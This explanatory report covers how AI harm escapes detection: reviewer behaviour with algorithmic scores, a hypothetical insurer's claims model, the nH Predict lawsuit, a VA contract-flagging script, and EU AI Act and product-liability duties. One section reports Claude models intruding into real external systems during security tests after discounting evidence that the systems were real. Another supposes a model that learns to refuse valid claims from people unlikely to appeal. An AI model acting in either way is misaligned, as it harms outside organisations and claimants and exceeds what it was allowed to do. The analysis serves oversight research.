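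Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, while the overall investigation rate stayed the same. Teams moved investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, but they did not investigate more children with high scores. Their notes suggest that they paid more attention to information the score left out, such as changes in a family's circumstances. Someone who judged the tool by how closely staff followed it would have missed the benefit.

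The evidence of benefit is promising but not overwhelming. Harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046) on an index that combined six kinds of hospital visit. Grimon and Mills had specified the six measures in advance, but not how they would combine them.

### When the displayed score was wrong

An older case from child protection gives some idea of how staff respond to a faulty tool. In 2016, Allegheny County began showing its hotline staff a risk score for each family. The tool marked the highest-risk calls as mandatory investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. A software fault then caused the tool to show some incorrect scores.

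De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Staff investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% when the score was too low and about 30% otherwise.

These results are evidence that people don't simply obey a displayed score, but they don't show that staff noticed the fault. Staff could listen to the allegation and open the original records, so they may have recognised a dangerous situation without giving the score much thought. They had also done the job before the tool arrived, and most of the scoring errors were small. The 57% also doesn't show how much harm the mistaken labels did, because nobody knows how many of those calls staff would have investigated anyway.

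Reviewers without good independent evidence may do much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

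### Reviewers of language-model output

Direct evidence on people who review language models' work is still limited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that nearly all the oversight studies it relies on predate long-running agents. It adds that a large volume of code passing through human approval doesn't show whether reviewers changed any decisions.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. This could be reasonable, since most of the commands are probably safe. To measure how often users catch dangerous commands, an evaluator has to know which commands are dangerous.

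The website Hyrax reports a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue.

The low catch rate is a serious warning, but it comes from a company that was promoting an automated alternative. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. People who approve requests quickly get through more of them, so careless reviewers could be overrepresented late in a session. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they read some kinds of output much more carefully than others.

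Professional reviewers miss errors too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court filing with invented case citations. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court caught them, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent. Participants were confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them.

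In the randomised trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors were probably not copying its assessments wholesale. The chatbot could still have changed individual decisions without leaving a consistent pattern in the notes.

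### How reviewers change with use

A short trial can miss changes in how people use a model. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. It proposes four measures, which the insurer could apply by comparing clerks with different histories in the same month.

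Suppose clerks catch 60% of the model's errors when they first use it but 40% after a year. Over the same year, the share of the old rules' errors they catch falls from 55% to 45%. The old rules still make 200 wrong recommendations a month.

| Clerks' experience with the model | System used this month | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | Old rules | 90 |
| None | Model | 120 |
| One year | Model | 180 |
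| One year | Old rules | 110 |

- **Immediate effect:** clerks who use the model for the first time wrongly refuse 120 − 90, or 30, more claims.
- **Habituation effect:** a year of use adds 180 − 120, or 60.
- **Global effect:** using the model throughout the year, compared with never using it, adds 180 − 90, or 90. This is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- **Skilling effect:** if the insurer takes the model away after a year, the clerks wrongly refuse 110 − 90, or 20, more claims than if they had never used it. They have lost some of their skill.

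A trial that ended after the first month would measure only the +30. A model could instead do harm at first and help once clerks learn to use it. In that case the insurer could train clerks on practice claims before they handle real ones.

Randomly assigning each claim to the model or the old rules doesn't solve the problem, even in a long trial, because every clerk would use the model for about half of their claims. If this caused half of the year's decline in the share of errors they catch, they would catch 50% of each system's errors. Scaled to a full month's claims, the model would lead to 150 wrong refusals and the old rules to 100. The trial would show 50 extra wrong refusals a month, when full adoption added 90.

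The bail trial randomised individual cases in this way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make it more plausible that one case did not affect the next. Wang and Baiocchi note that an earlier analysis of the trial found no such influence, although its authors acknowledged that their test might have been too weak. In the Colorado trial, the same staff also handled families with and without scores, so the results may not show what would happen after years of constant use.

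Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning some clerks to use the model throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. A trial with 12 monthly periods has 24 such schedules, so it needs at least 24 clerks to cover them all, and many more for reliable estimates. The method also assumes that the model stays the same and that clerks aren't influenced by colleagues on other schedules.

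### Who caused the extra 60 refusals?

When the catch rate falls from 60% to 40%, the cause of the 60 additional wrong refusals depends on why the rate fell. Suppose clerks became less careful because they got used to the model, and would still have caught 55% of the old rules' errors if the insurer had never adopted the model. The additional 60 are then part of the effect of adopting the model. That effect rises from +30 to +90 wrong refusals, although the model's recommendations are no worse.

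Now suppose the insurer doubled each clerk's workload. With the model in place, that decision caused the extra 60 wrong refusals. It would have weakened review of the old rules too. If clerks would have caught only 35% of the old rules' errors, 130 wrong refusals would have remained. The model's effect compared with the old rules is therefore 180 − 130, or +50. This is more than the original +30 because weaker review lets through more of the additional errors that the model makes.

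The insurer can investigate by comparing new and experienced users of the model who have the same workload, or by restoring the old workload for some randomly chosen clerks. Either way, it needs to measure how often the clerks catch recommendations it knows to be wrong. It can identify these through staff audits like those in a live trial, or it can plant errors and correct them before any letter goes out.

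The remedy need not address the cause. The insurer could bring wrong refusals back to 120 by restoring the 60% catch rate. The supplier could do the same by cutting wrong recommendations from 300 to 200, if clerks caught 40% of those. But the supplier's own tests would still show a 3% error rate after the catch rate fell, so it would have no reason to think anything had changed unless the insurer told it.

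## Cases where the harm appeared far from the model

When the hypothetical insurer's clerks began to miss more errors, the extra refusals appeared in the insurer's records but not in the supplier's tests. Four real cases follow a similar pattern, involving a hospital risk score, a tool that predicts nursing-home stays, a script that flagged government contracts, and language models that reached real computer systems during security tests.

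Hoffmann (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts cases of this kind into six mechanisms of harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* draws on the AI Incident Database, a collection of more than 1,200 harmful events and near misses. Three of the mechanisms are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures (errors, malfunctions or bias), failures of human oversight, and integration harm. Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but does damage because of the setting an organisation uses it in.

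Starbucks used an algorithm to schedule shifts based on predicted customer numbers. Workers' hours changed constantly and at short notice, so they struggled to plan their lives or count on an income. In Chicago, a system that detects gunfire led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers took longer to reach people who had called 911. Tests of the customer forecasts or the gunfire detector would not have measured these harms.

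Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents from a database and found that 89 involved an AI failure, more than any other mechanism. This doesn't show that integration harm is rare, because the database depends on journalists, who are more likely to report a spectacular malfunction than a slower police response.

### A health score that predicted cost

US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used algorithm of this type. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital in the study automatically considered the top 3% for its extra-care programme. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the programme's cut-off, they had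 about 26% more chronic illnesses.

The developer introduced the error when choosing what to predict. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health-care costs as a substitute for how much care the patient needed. But patients did not have equal access to care, and the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Even a correct prediction of a Black patient's costs therefore underestimated the patient's need.

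This explains why ordinary testing missed the problem. A developer who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found that the algorithm, which didn't use race as an input, worked about equally well for both groups. The disparity became visible only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the illnesses in patients' medical records. Doctors could recommend patients with lower scores for the programme, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the bias.

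In the best-known result, removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated this by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. The baseline is therefore an ideal allocation, much like the faultless recommender in the insurance example.

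Obermeyer and colleagues made a more practical comparison by training new models on the same patients' data with different targets. When a model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 26.7%. Changing the target nearly doubled their share but left it far below 46.5%, so anyone considering retraining the algorithm should not expect the larger improvement.

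The researchers also worked with the algorithm's developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost. Before the change, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Afterwards, they had 7,758 more. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports this as an 84% reduction in bias.

These figures show which patients the algorithm selected but not what happened to those it missed. To estimate how many hospital stays or deaths resulted, an analyst would also need to know how much the extra-care programme helped patients near the cut-off. The algorithm did not create the unequal access to care that lowered Black patients' costs, but it carried the effect of that inequality into the selection of patients for extra care.

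### nH Predict and nursing-home stays

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people. UnitedHealth Group sells these plans and owns naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility.

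The dispute is about how UnitedHealth uses nH Predict's estimate of a patient's length of stay. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care. They say the company told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and disciplined those who departed from the predictions. They also allege that employees refused to show patients their nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary.

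In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, describes the lead case. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter adds that Humana, another large insurer that used the AI tool, faces a similar lawsuit.

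UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other health professionals, can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator is unsure whether the plan covers a stay, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians. Only these physicians issue denials on medical grounds, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict.

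Even if this is true, the tool could still affect when a patient loses coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group, coordinators use nH Predict to help choose the date of the next review, but make the final choice themselves. Suppose a prediction leads a coordinator to review a case on day 14 instead of day 21, and the physician would deny further coverage on either date. The patient would then lose a week of coverage because of a prediction the physician never saw. It is unclear from the company's account how often this happens, if at all.

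#### What the 90% figure measures

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of denials that insurers or judges reverse on appeal. They plead this "upon information and belief", which means they have yet to prove it. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegation.

A reversal rate is a poor measure of a tool's error rate, because people who appeal may have much stronger cases than people who don't. The plaintiffs also say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 99,800. The share of wrong denials could then be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

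The 0.2% figure is doubtful here because the complaint's footnote attributes it to a report on plans sold through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance. For Medicare Advantage as a whole, Potter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so over 300,000 denials, or about a tenth of the total, were reversed. This suggests that wrong denials are common, but these figures cover all insurers and services, including many decisions in which nH Predict was not used.

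A reversal also applies to the decision to deny care, not to nH Predict's prediction. The physician may have ignored an accurate prediction, or the patient may have won by supplying new documents. The invented insurer's reversal rate could be just as misleading. It upholds 2,700 correct refusals and 120 wrong ones a month, so about 4% of its refusals are wrong. If ten policyholders appealed and nine won, a critic could still report a 90% reversal rate.

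#### Separating the tool from the company that runs it

Denial rates are more useful evidence, but they don't isolate the tool's effect either. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealth denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) notes that denial rates rose each year as the company brought in automated processes. The *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota describes the rate as more than doubling after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

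This comparison has three weaknesses. naviHealth began managing care for UnitedHealth's plans on 1 July 2019 and brought nH Predict with it, so a change after that date could come from the tool or from naviHealth's staff or policies. The rise from 10.9% to 22.7% happened while the tool was already in use. The pandemic also disrupted hospitals and insurers during those years.

UnitedHealth's own account provides two better comparisons, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. naviHealth also managed care in these hospitals, but the company says it never used nH Predict there. If denials rose much more in skilled nursing facilities than in these hospitals after July 2019, naviHealth's general policies would be a less likely explanation for the difference. An analyst would still have to allow for the different patients in each setting.

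The second comparison uses a change in May 2023, when coordinators stopped using nH Predict for advance approval requests but kept using it for patients already in a facility. If denials of advance approval then fell relative to denials of continued stays, that would be some evidence that the tool had increased advance approval denials. It would not be conclusive, because the Medicare agency had published new rules for these plans a month earlier, and those rules might have affected the two kinds of review differently.

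The plaintiffs may not get the records they would need for the first comparison. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused their request for documents on policies and practices in facilities that do not use the tool, because it found the documents irrelevant to a breach of contract. Those facilities are the natural control group for a causal analysis. The court ordered the company to produce records from 2017 onwards and documents on how nH Predict works and what its makers wanted it to achieve. But it didn't require the company to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs' experts may be unable to rerun the tool on individual cases.

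#### The state of the case

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. Both depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court has deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes those decisions.

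In its latest answer, filed on 4 September 2026, UnitedHealth Group denies the core allegations and argues that third parties or the plaintiffs themselves caused any injury. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the plaintiffs' deadline for disclosing experts to 14 October (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, includes no ruling on the merits or on whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of a wider class.

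A victory for the plaintiffs wouldn't establish how many denials nH Predict caused. The company could have broken its promise in a case where a physician would have denied care anyway. It could also have kept the promise while the tool shortened patients' coverage by prompting earlier reviews. The public evidence is not enough to count the denials the tool caused or to conclude that it caused none.

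### A tool that flagged contracts for cancellation

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, was looking for contracts to cancel. An engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, which was set up that year to cut federal spending, wrote a script that used a language model to identify contracts the VA could do without. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, obtained the code and described it in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025).

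The script sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model's instructions were to protect direct patient care and to flag services that VA employees could easily provide themselves. But the instructions didn't explain what those employees could do, so the model had to guess. The tool estimated that more than a thousand contracts were each worth $34 million, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

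Much of the error therefore came from what the script gave the model. A more capable model might have made fewer mistakes about value, but it couldn't have read pages that the script left out. A developer who tested the model on complete contracts with clear instructions would have seen much better results than the VA did.

People were supposed to catch the errors. The engineer acknowledged mistakes and told ProPublica that nobody should simply run the code and follow its output. Officials made the final decisions, but the VA had released few details of what it cancelled, so outsiders could not tell how carefully officials had checked the list. Reviewers who saw only a contract's label and a short summary would have had little chance of noticing that the model had missed an important clause.

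VA officials said they had ended nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The tool didn't necessarily cause these cancellations, since officials might have chosen some of the same contracts without it. ProPublica could also have missed other cancelled contracts on the list.

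To estimate the tool's effect, an analyst would need to compare how often officials cancelled flagged contracts with how often they cancelled similar contracts that the tool had passed. The analyst could use the 10,000-character limit as a natural experiment by comparing contracts that first mention patient care just before the limit with those that first mention it just after. Finding out whether the cancellations harmed any veterans would still require a separate study of hospitals and research projects.

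### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued their tasks. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

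The harm required both problems. The models' actions would have affected nothing outside the test if the environments had been isolated, and the connection alone would have done no damage if the models had stopped when the evidence suggested that the systems were real. As with the insurer's model and clerks, counting the incidents once against the test operators and once against the models would double the total.

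Isolation would almost certainly have prevented the intrusions, because the models would have had no route to an outside system. It is much harder to say whether using a different model would have prevented them. To test this, an analyst would have to put several models in the same situation many times, in a closed copy of the environment that gave them the same evidence that it was real. Even then the result could be wrong, because a model that recognised the copy as another test might behave differently.

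The two remedies also cover different risks. Repairing the connection protects people from any model in that test environment, but a reckless model could still do harm when a deployer gives it access to real systems for ordinary work. Training the model to stop when it is unsure could help in both settings, though checking that the training worked is harder.

The incidents were difficult to see from the test results because an action could look like progress on the assigned task whether its target was simulated or real. Similarly, a benchmark can score a run as solved even if the agent destroyed the only copy of someone's data. Evidence of the incidents' consequences was in the records of the organisations whose systems the models entered. Anthropic could assess its models' behaviour from its own records, but judging that behaviour reckless doesn't measure the harm to those organisations.

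### Whether "integration harm" fits

Only one of the four cases fits the term "integration harm" well, even though the term seems a natural name for harm that appears far from a model. That case could also be placed in another category.

| Case | Closest mechanism in Hoffmann's scheme | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Health score | Integration harm | Hoffmann counts biased output as an AI failure |
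| nH Predict | Depends on disputed facts | The parties disagree about whether the tool influenced denials |
| VA contracts | AI failure and failure of human oversight | Much of the error came from the script around the model |
| Security tests | AI failure | The models also needed a faulty connection to do harm |

The health score predicted costs accurately, and nobody attacked or deliberately misused it. The harm came from using predicted cost to decide who needed care, which closely matches the definition of integration harm. But someone who regards the choice of what to predict as part of the system could call the result biased and classify the same harm as an AI failure.

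The classification of nH Predict depends on what the court or later research establishes. If physicians made every decision independently but the tool's predictions made some reviews happen earlier, the result could be integration harm. If staff followed predictions they should have overruled, it would be a failure of human oversight. The plaintiffs allege something closer to intentional harm. Hoffmann acknowledges such cases are hard to judge without knowing how a company made its decisions, and treats harm as unintentional without evidence to the contrary.

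Hoffmann's scheme also requires a chain of harm, a series of events that directly links an AI system's behaviour to the harm. That link remains unproved for nH Predict and for most of the cancelled VA contracts. An incident can therefore appear in a database with a plausible mechanism before anyone has estimated how much difference the AI made.

The category is still useful for choosing a remedy. If a system is doing its intended job and the setting makes the result harmful, improving its accuracy at that job may not help. A more accurate predictor of cost would still have underestimated Black patients' needs. The other cases call for changes to both a model and the process around it. Hoffmann allows one incident to involve several mechanisms, which is more realistic than assigning each case to a single category.

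### How harm stays hidden

Five conditions recur in these cases. The table lists a check that could reveal each one.

| Why the harm is hard to see | Where it appears most clearly | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model accurately predicts the wrong thing | Health score | Compare its output with a separate measure of need |
| A handoff drops information | VA contracts | Rerun a sample with the complete documents |
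| Human review changes little | Disputed in nH Predict, unclear at the VA | Count how often reviewers correct known errors |
| Each person sees only a few cases | Health score | Audit results for whole groups |
| Another organisation has the evidence | Security tests | Link the model's records to reports from those affected |

Even extensive testing can miss a wrong target, because the test often uses the same target. Suppose the invented insurer trained its model to predict which refusals policyholders would accept without appealing. The model might become very good at this by refusing valid claims from people who were unlikely to complain. Its accuracy would improve while more people went without money they were owed. The insurer would discover this only by checking a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed, against the policies.

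Even obvious errors can pass through human review. Hoffmann describes software that an international testing company used to catch people who had someone else take their English test for a UK visa. It flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before the company declared a flagged test invalid. The company declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and classified the rest as questionable, so the review cleared none of them. The UK government then cancelled thousands of visas.

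An employee who listened to one recording might have had no reason to doubt the software, but the total should have alerted anyone who looked at it. Smaller errors can be harder to notice at scale. If 40 clerks shared the invented insurer's reviews, each would uphold about 70 refusals a month, three of them wrongly. No clerk would see anything unusual, but the insurer would wrongly refuse 1,440 people a year.

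Reviewers may also notice an error and have good reason not to correct it. Many US states require doctors to consult a drug database that includes NarxCare, a tool that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, and some patients who need medication have trouble getting it. If naviHealth did discipline staff who departed from the predicted length of stay, its coordinators would have faced similar pressure. This problem differs from the loss of attention that can weaken review over time, and more training in spotting errors wouldn't solve it.

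Complaints can expose harm that a company's tests miss, but only if someone investigates them. In Arkansas, an algorithm set home-care hours for people with disabilities. It mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of those in the programme. According to Hoffmann, people had been complaining about its decisions, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The people affected knew that their care had changed while their health had not, but the agency and its supplier had the rest of the evidence needed to find the fault.

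## Who holds the evidence and what the law requires

In the claims pipeline, as in Arkansas, nobody has all the evidence needed to explain a wrong decision. The supplier has the model, the insurer has the decisions, and the policyholder knows what happened after the letter arrived. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that this is typical of AI supply chains, because each organisation can generally see and control only the parts it manages.

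### What each party can see

| Party | What it usually has | What it usually lacks | What it can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests, answers and model versions | Reviewers' decisions and final outcomes | Test the model and rerun stored requests |
| Deployer | Documents, recommendations, reviews and decisions | The model's internals and notice of some updates | Run trials, audit decisions and replay most steps |
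| Outside evaluator | Whatever the other parties provide | Whatever they leave out | Depends on the access it gets |
| Affected person | A letter and their own documents | Other people's cases and the internal records | Appeal or complain |

The insurer can best estimate the model's effect, because it can randomise claims and check which refusals were wrong. But it can't restore a model version that the supplier has withdrawn. The supplier can measure its model's error rate but not the pass-through rate, because it never learns what the clerks decided.

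In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) warn that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Business software often logs what enters and leaves an AI service but omits the model version, the retrieved documents and the thresholds that shaped the result. An insurer with such logs could count its refusals but would struggle to rerun the process that produced them.

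An outside evaluator who has only the model can run benchmarks. An evaluator who also has the traces can ask AI judges to look for errors, but must be able to run the pipeline to test the judges' verdicts. Publishing a model's weights is of limited help because, as Neumann and Singh point out, the software around the model can remain hidden.

The policyholder can appeal but can't tell which component went wrong or whether similar claims had the same outcome. Many people will never suspect an error. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, note that people affected by widespread harms may not realise it at the time, which limits any system that relies on their reports.

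### Joining the records

Four additions would let the parties follow a claim from the invoice to the outcome, but each has a cost.

| Addition | What it allows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A shared case number | Matching a model's answer to the clerk's decision and the letter | Makes it easier to track a person across systems |
| A version stamp on each answer | Comparing outcomes under different versions | Reveals when the supplier changes its product |
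| Stored prompts and documents | Replaying the claim | Keeps medical and financial details for longer |
| Outcome feedback | Measuring the pass-through rate | Exposes the insurer's mistakes to its supplier |

Suppose the insurer audits its decisions and sends the supplier the results with matching case numbers. The supplier finds that 100 of its model's 300 monthly errors involve policy exclusions. Clerks miss 70 of these and 50 of the other 200, so exclusions account for a third of the model's errors but 58% of the wrong refusals. Without the feedback, the supplier might have concentrated on the other errors because there are more of them.

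The case number should also identify each submission to the model, because the insurer may send the same claim several times as new documents arrive. Otherwise, the supplier could match the final decision to a recommendation that the insurer had already discarded.

The insurer can protect policyholders by labelling each case with a random number and withholding the list that links the numbers to names. This doesn't make the records anonymous, because an invoice may name a patient and an illness. The insurer could instead match the records itself and share only totals, but then the supplier couldn't examine individual errors.

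Checking for discrimination requires even more sensitive data. Raman and colleagues want deployers to record which social groups their users belong to, but warn that this could expose non-citizens and queer people to surveillance. They recommend collecting as little of this data as possible, storing it separately, and restricting access to auditors and public agencies where necessary. Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Neumann and Singh note that publishing a model's safety instructions could help attackers get around them, and suggest selective disclosure. An independent auditor could examine both companies' records under a confidentiality agreement without making either set public.

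### When European law requires an incident report

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, includes reporting and logging duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these results:

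- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market. If the insurer built its claims system around another company's model, it would probably be both the system's provider and its deployer. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete first report, so it doesn't have to finish a causal study before the deadline.

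The Commission's draft uses a version of the "but for" test. An incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. It can still be a cause when a human decision comes between it and the harm, such as when a doctor chooses the wrong treatment because an AI system misread a medical scan, or a lender refuses a loan because of a faulty credit score.

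The draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. The boundary of this exclusion is unclear, since a doctor who accepts a wrong scan reading has also made an error. The insurer would struggle to rely on it, because clerks who miss 40% of the model's errors every month are making expected errors.

Most of the insurer's wrong refusals would still not require a report. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't name claims handling, so the system might fall outside these rules. Even for a high-risk system, the draft would require reports about fundamental rights only for significant, large-scale infringements, such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Scattered wrong refusals probably wouldn't qualify, though a pattern of refusing claims from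 one ethnic group might.

#### Logs and preserved evidence

*Article 12 Record-keeping*, as published by SpringLex, also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but for most systems the article doesn't list the fields a log must contain. A company might therefore comply without recording a case number that its supplier can use, or the eventual outcome for the person affected.

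After an incident, the provider must investigate without delay and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft treats software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as possible alterations. These rules could preserve the version of the system needed for a replay, but only if the provider hears about the incident in time. Under the draft, deployers should therefore inform providers within 24 hours of identifying an incident.

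#### What applies in December 2026

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements, including logging, to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

The regulation doesn't explicitly give Article 73 a new date, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are among those postponed. Latvia's central bank confirms in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that incident reporting will start on the same two dates. The bank still lists the Commission's guidance as a draft, so the causation test could change.

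A high-risk system already in use when the requirements begin will come under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The same regulation gives the AI Office, the Commission's body for enforcing the Act, new powers to order companies to provide access to their AI systems and retain relevant data. These orders would be especially useful when two companies each hold half of the evidence. However, the powers mainly cover systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems.

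#### General-purpose models

The postponement doesn't affect a separate duty for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models. Since August 2025, these developers have had to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and its ninth safety commitment covers incident reporting.

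*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists reporting deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Developers must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

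The EU AI Act's reporting duties take effect at different times. Developers of the most powerful models must already report serious incidents, although they seldom see what happens downstream. Companies that use high-risk systems often do see it, but the Act doesn't yet require them to tell the developer. Banks and insurers must report major IT incidents under a separate EU law, but a model that runs normally while giving bad advice may not look like an IT incident.

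### Liability for defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), sets compensation rules for products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, and some may be late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

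Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The preamble makes clear that software is a product even when people use it through the cloud, and that AI providers count as manufacturers.

The maker of a component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer added it or agreed to its addition. The component maker has a defence if the defect resulted from the product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. A model supplier might use this defence if the product sent the model only the beginning of each document, as the script for the Department of Veterans Affairs did.

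A mistake by someone else doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If a defective scan reader and an inattentive doctor together cause an injury, the scan reader's manufacturer can't reduce the compensation because the doctor was also at fault. When several companies are liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. That company can then seek contributions from the others under national law. Shapley values might help divide the amount among the companies, but the Directive doesn't prescribe a method.

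#### Getting evidence and proving causation

The Directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

The Directive requires claimants to prove causation, among other things, so a request for comparison records like those the US court refused to order in the nH Predict case might be easier to justify. A court could still find the request disproportionate.

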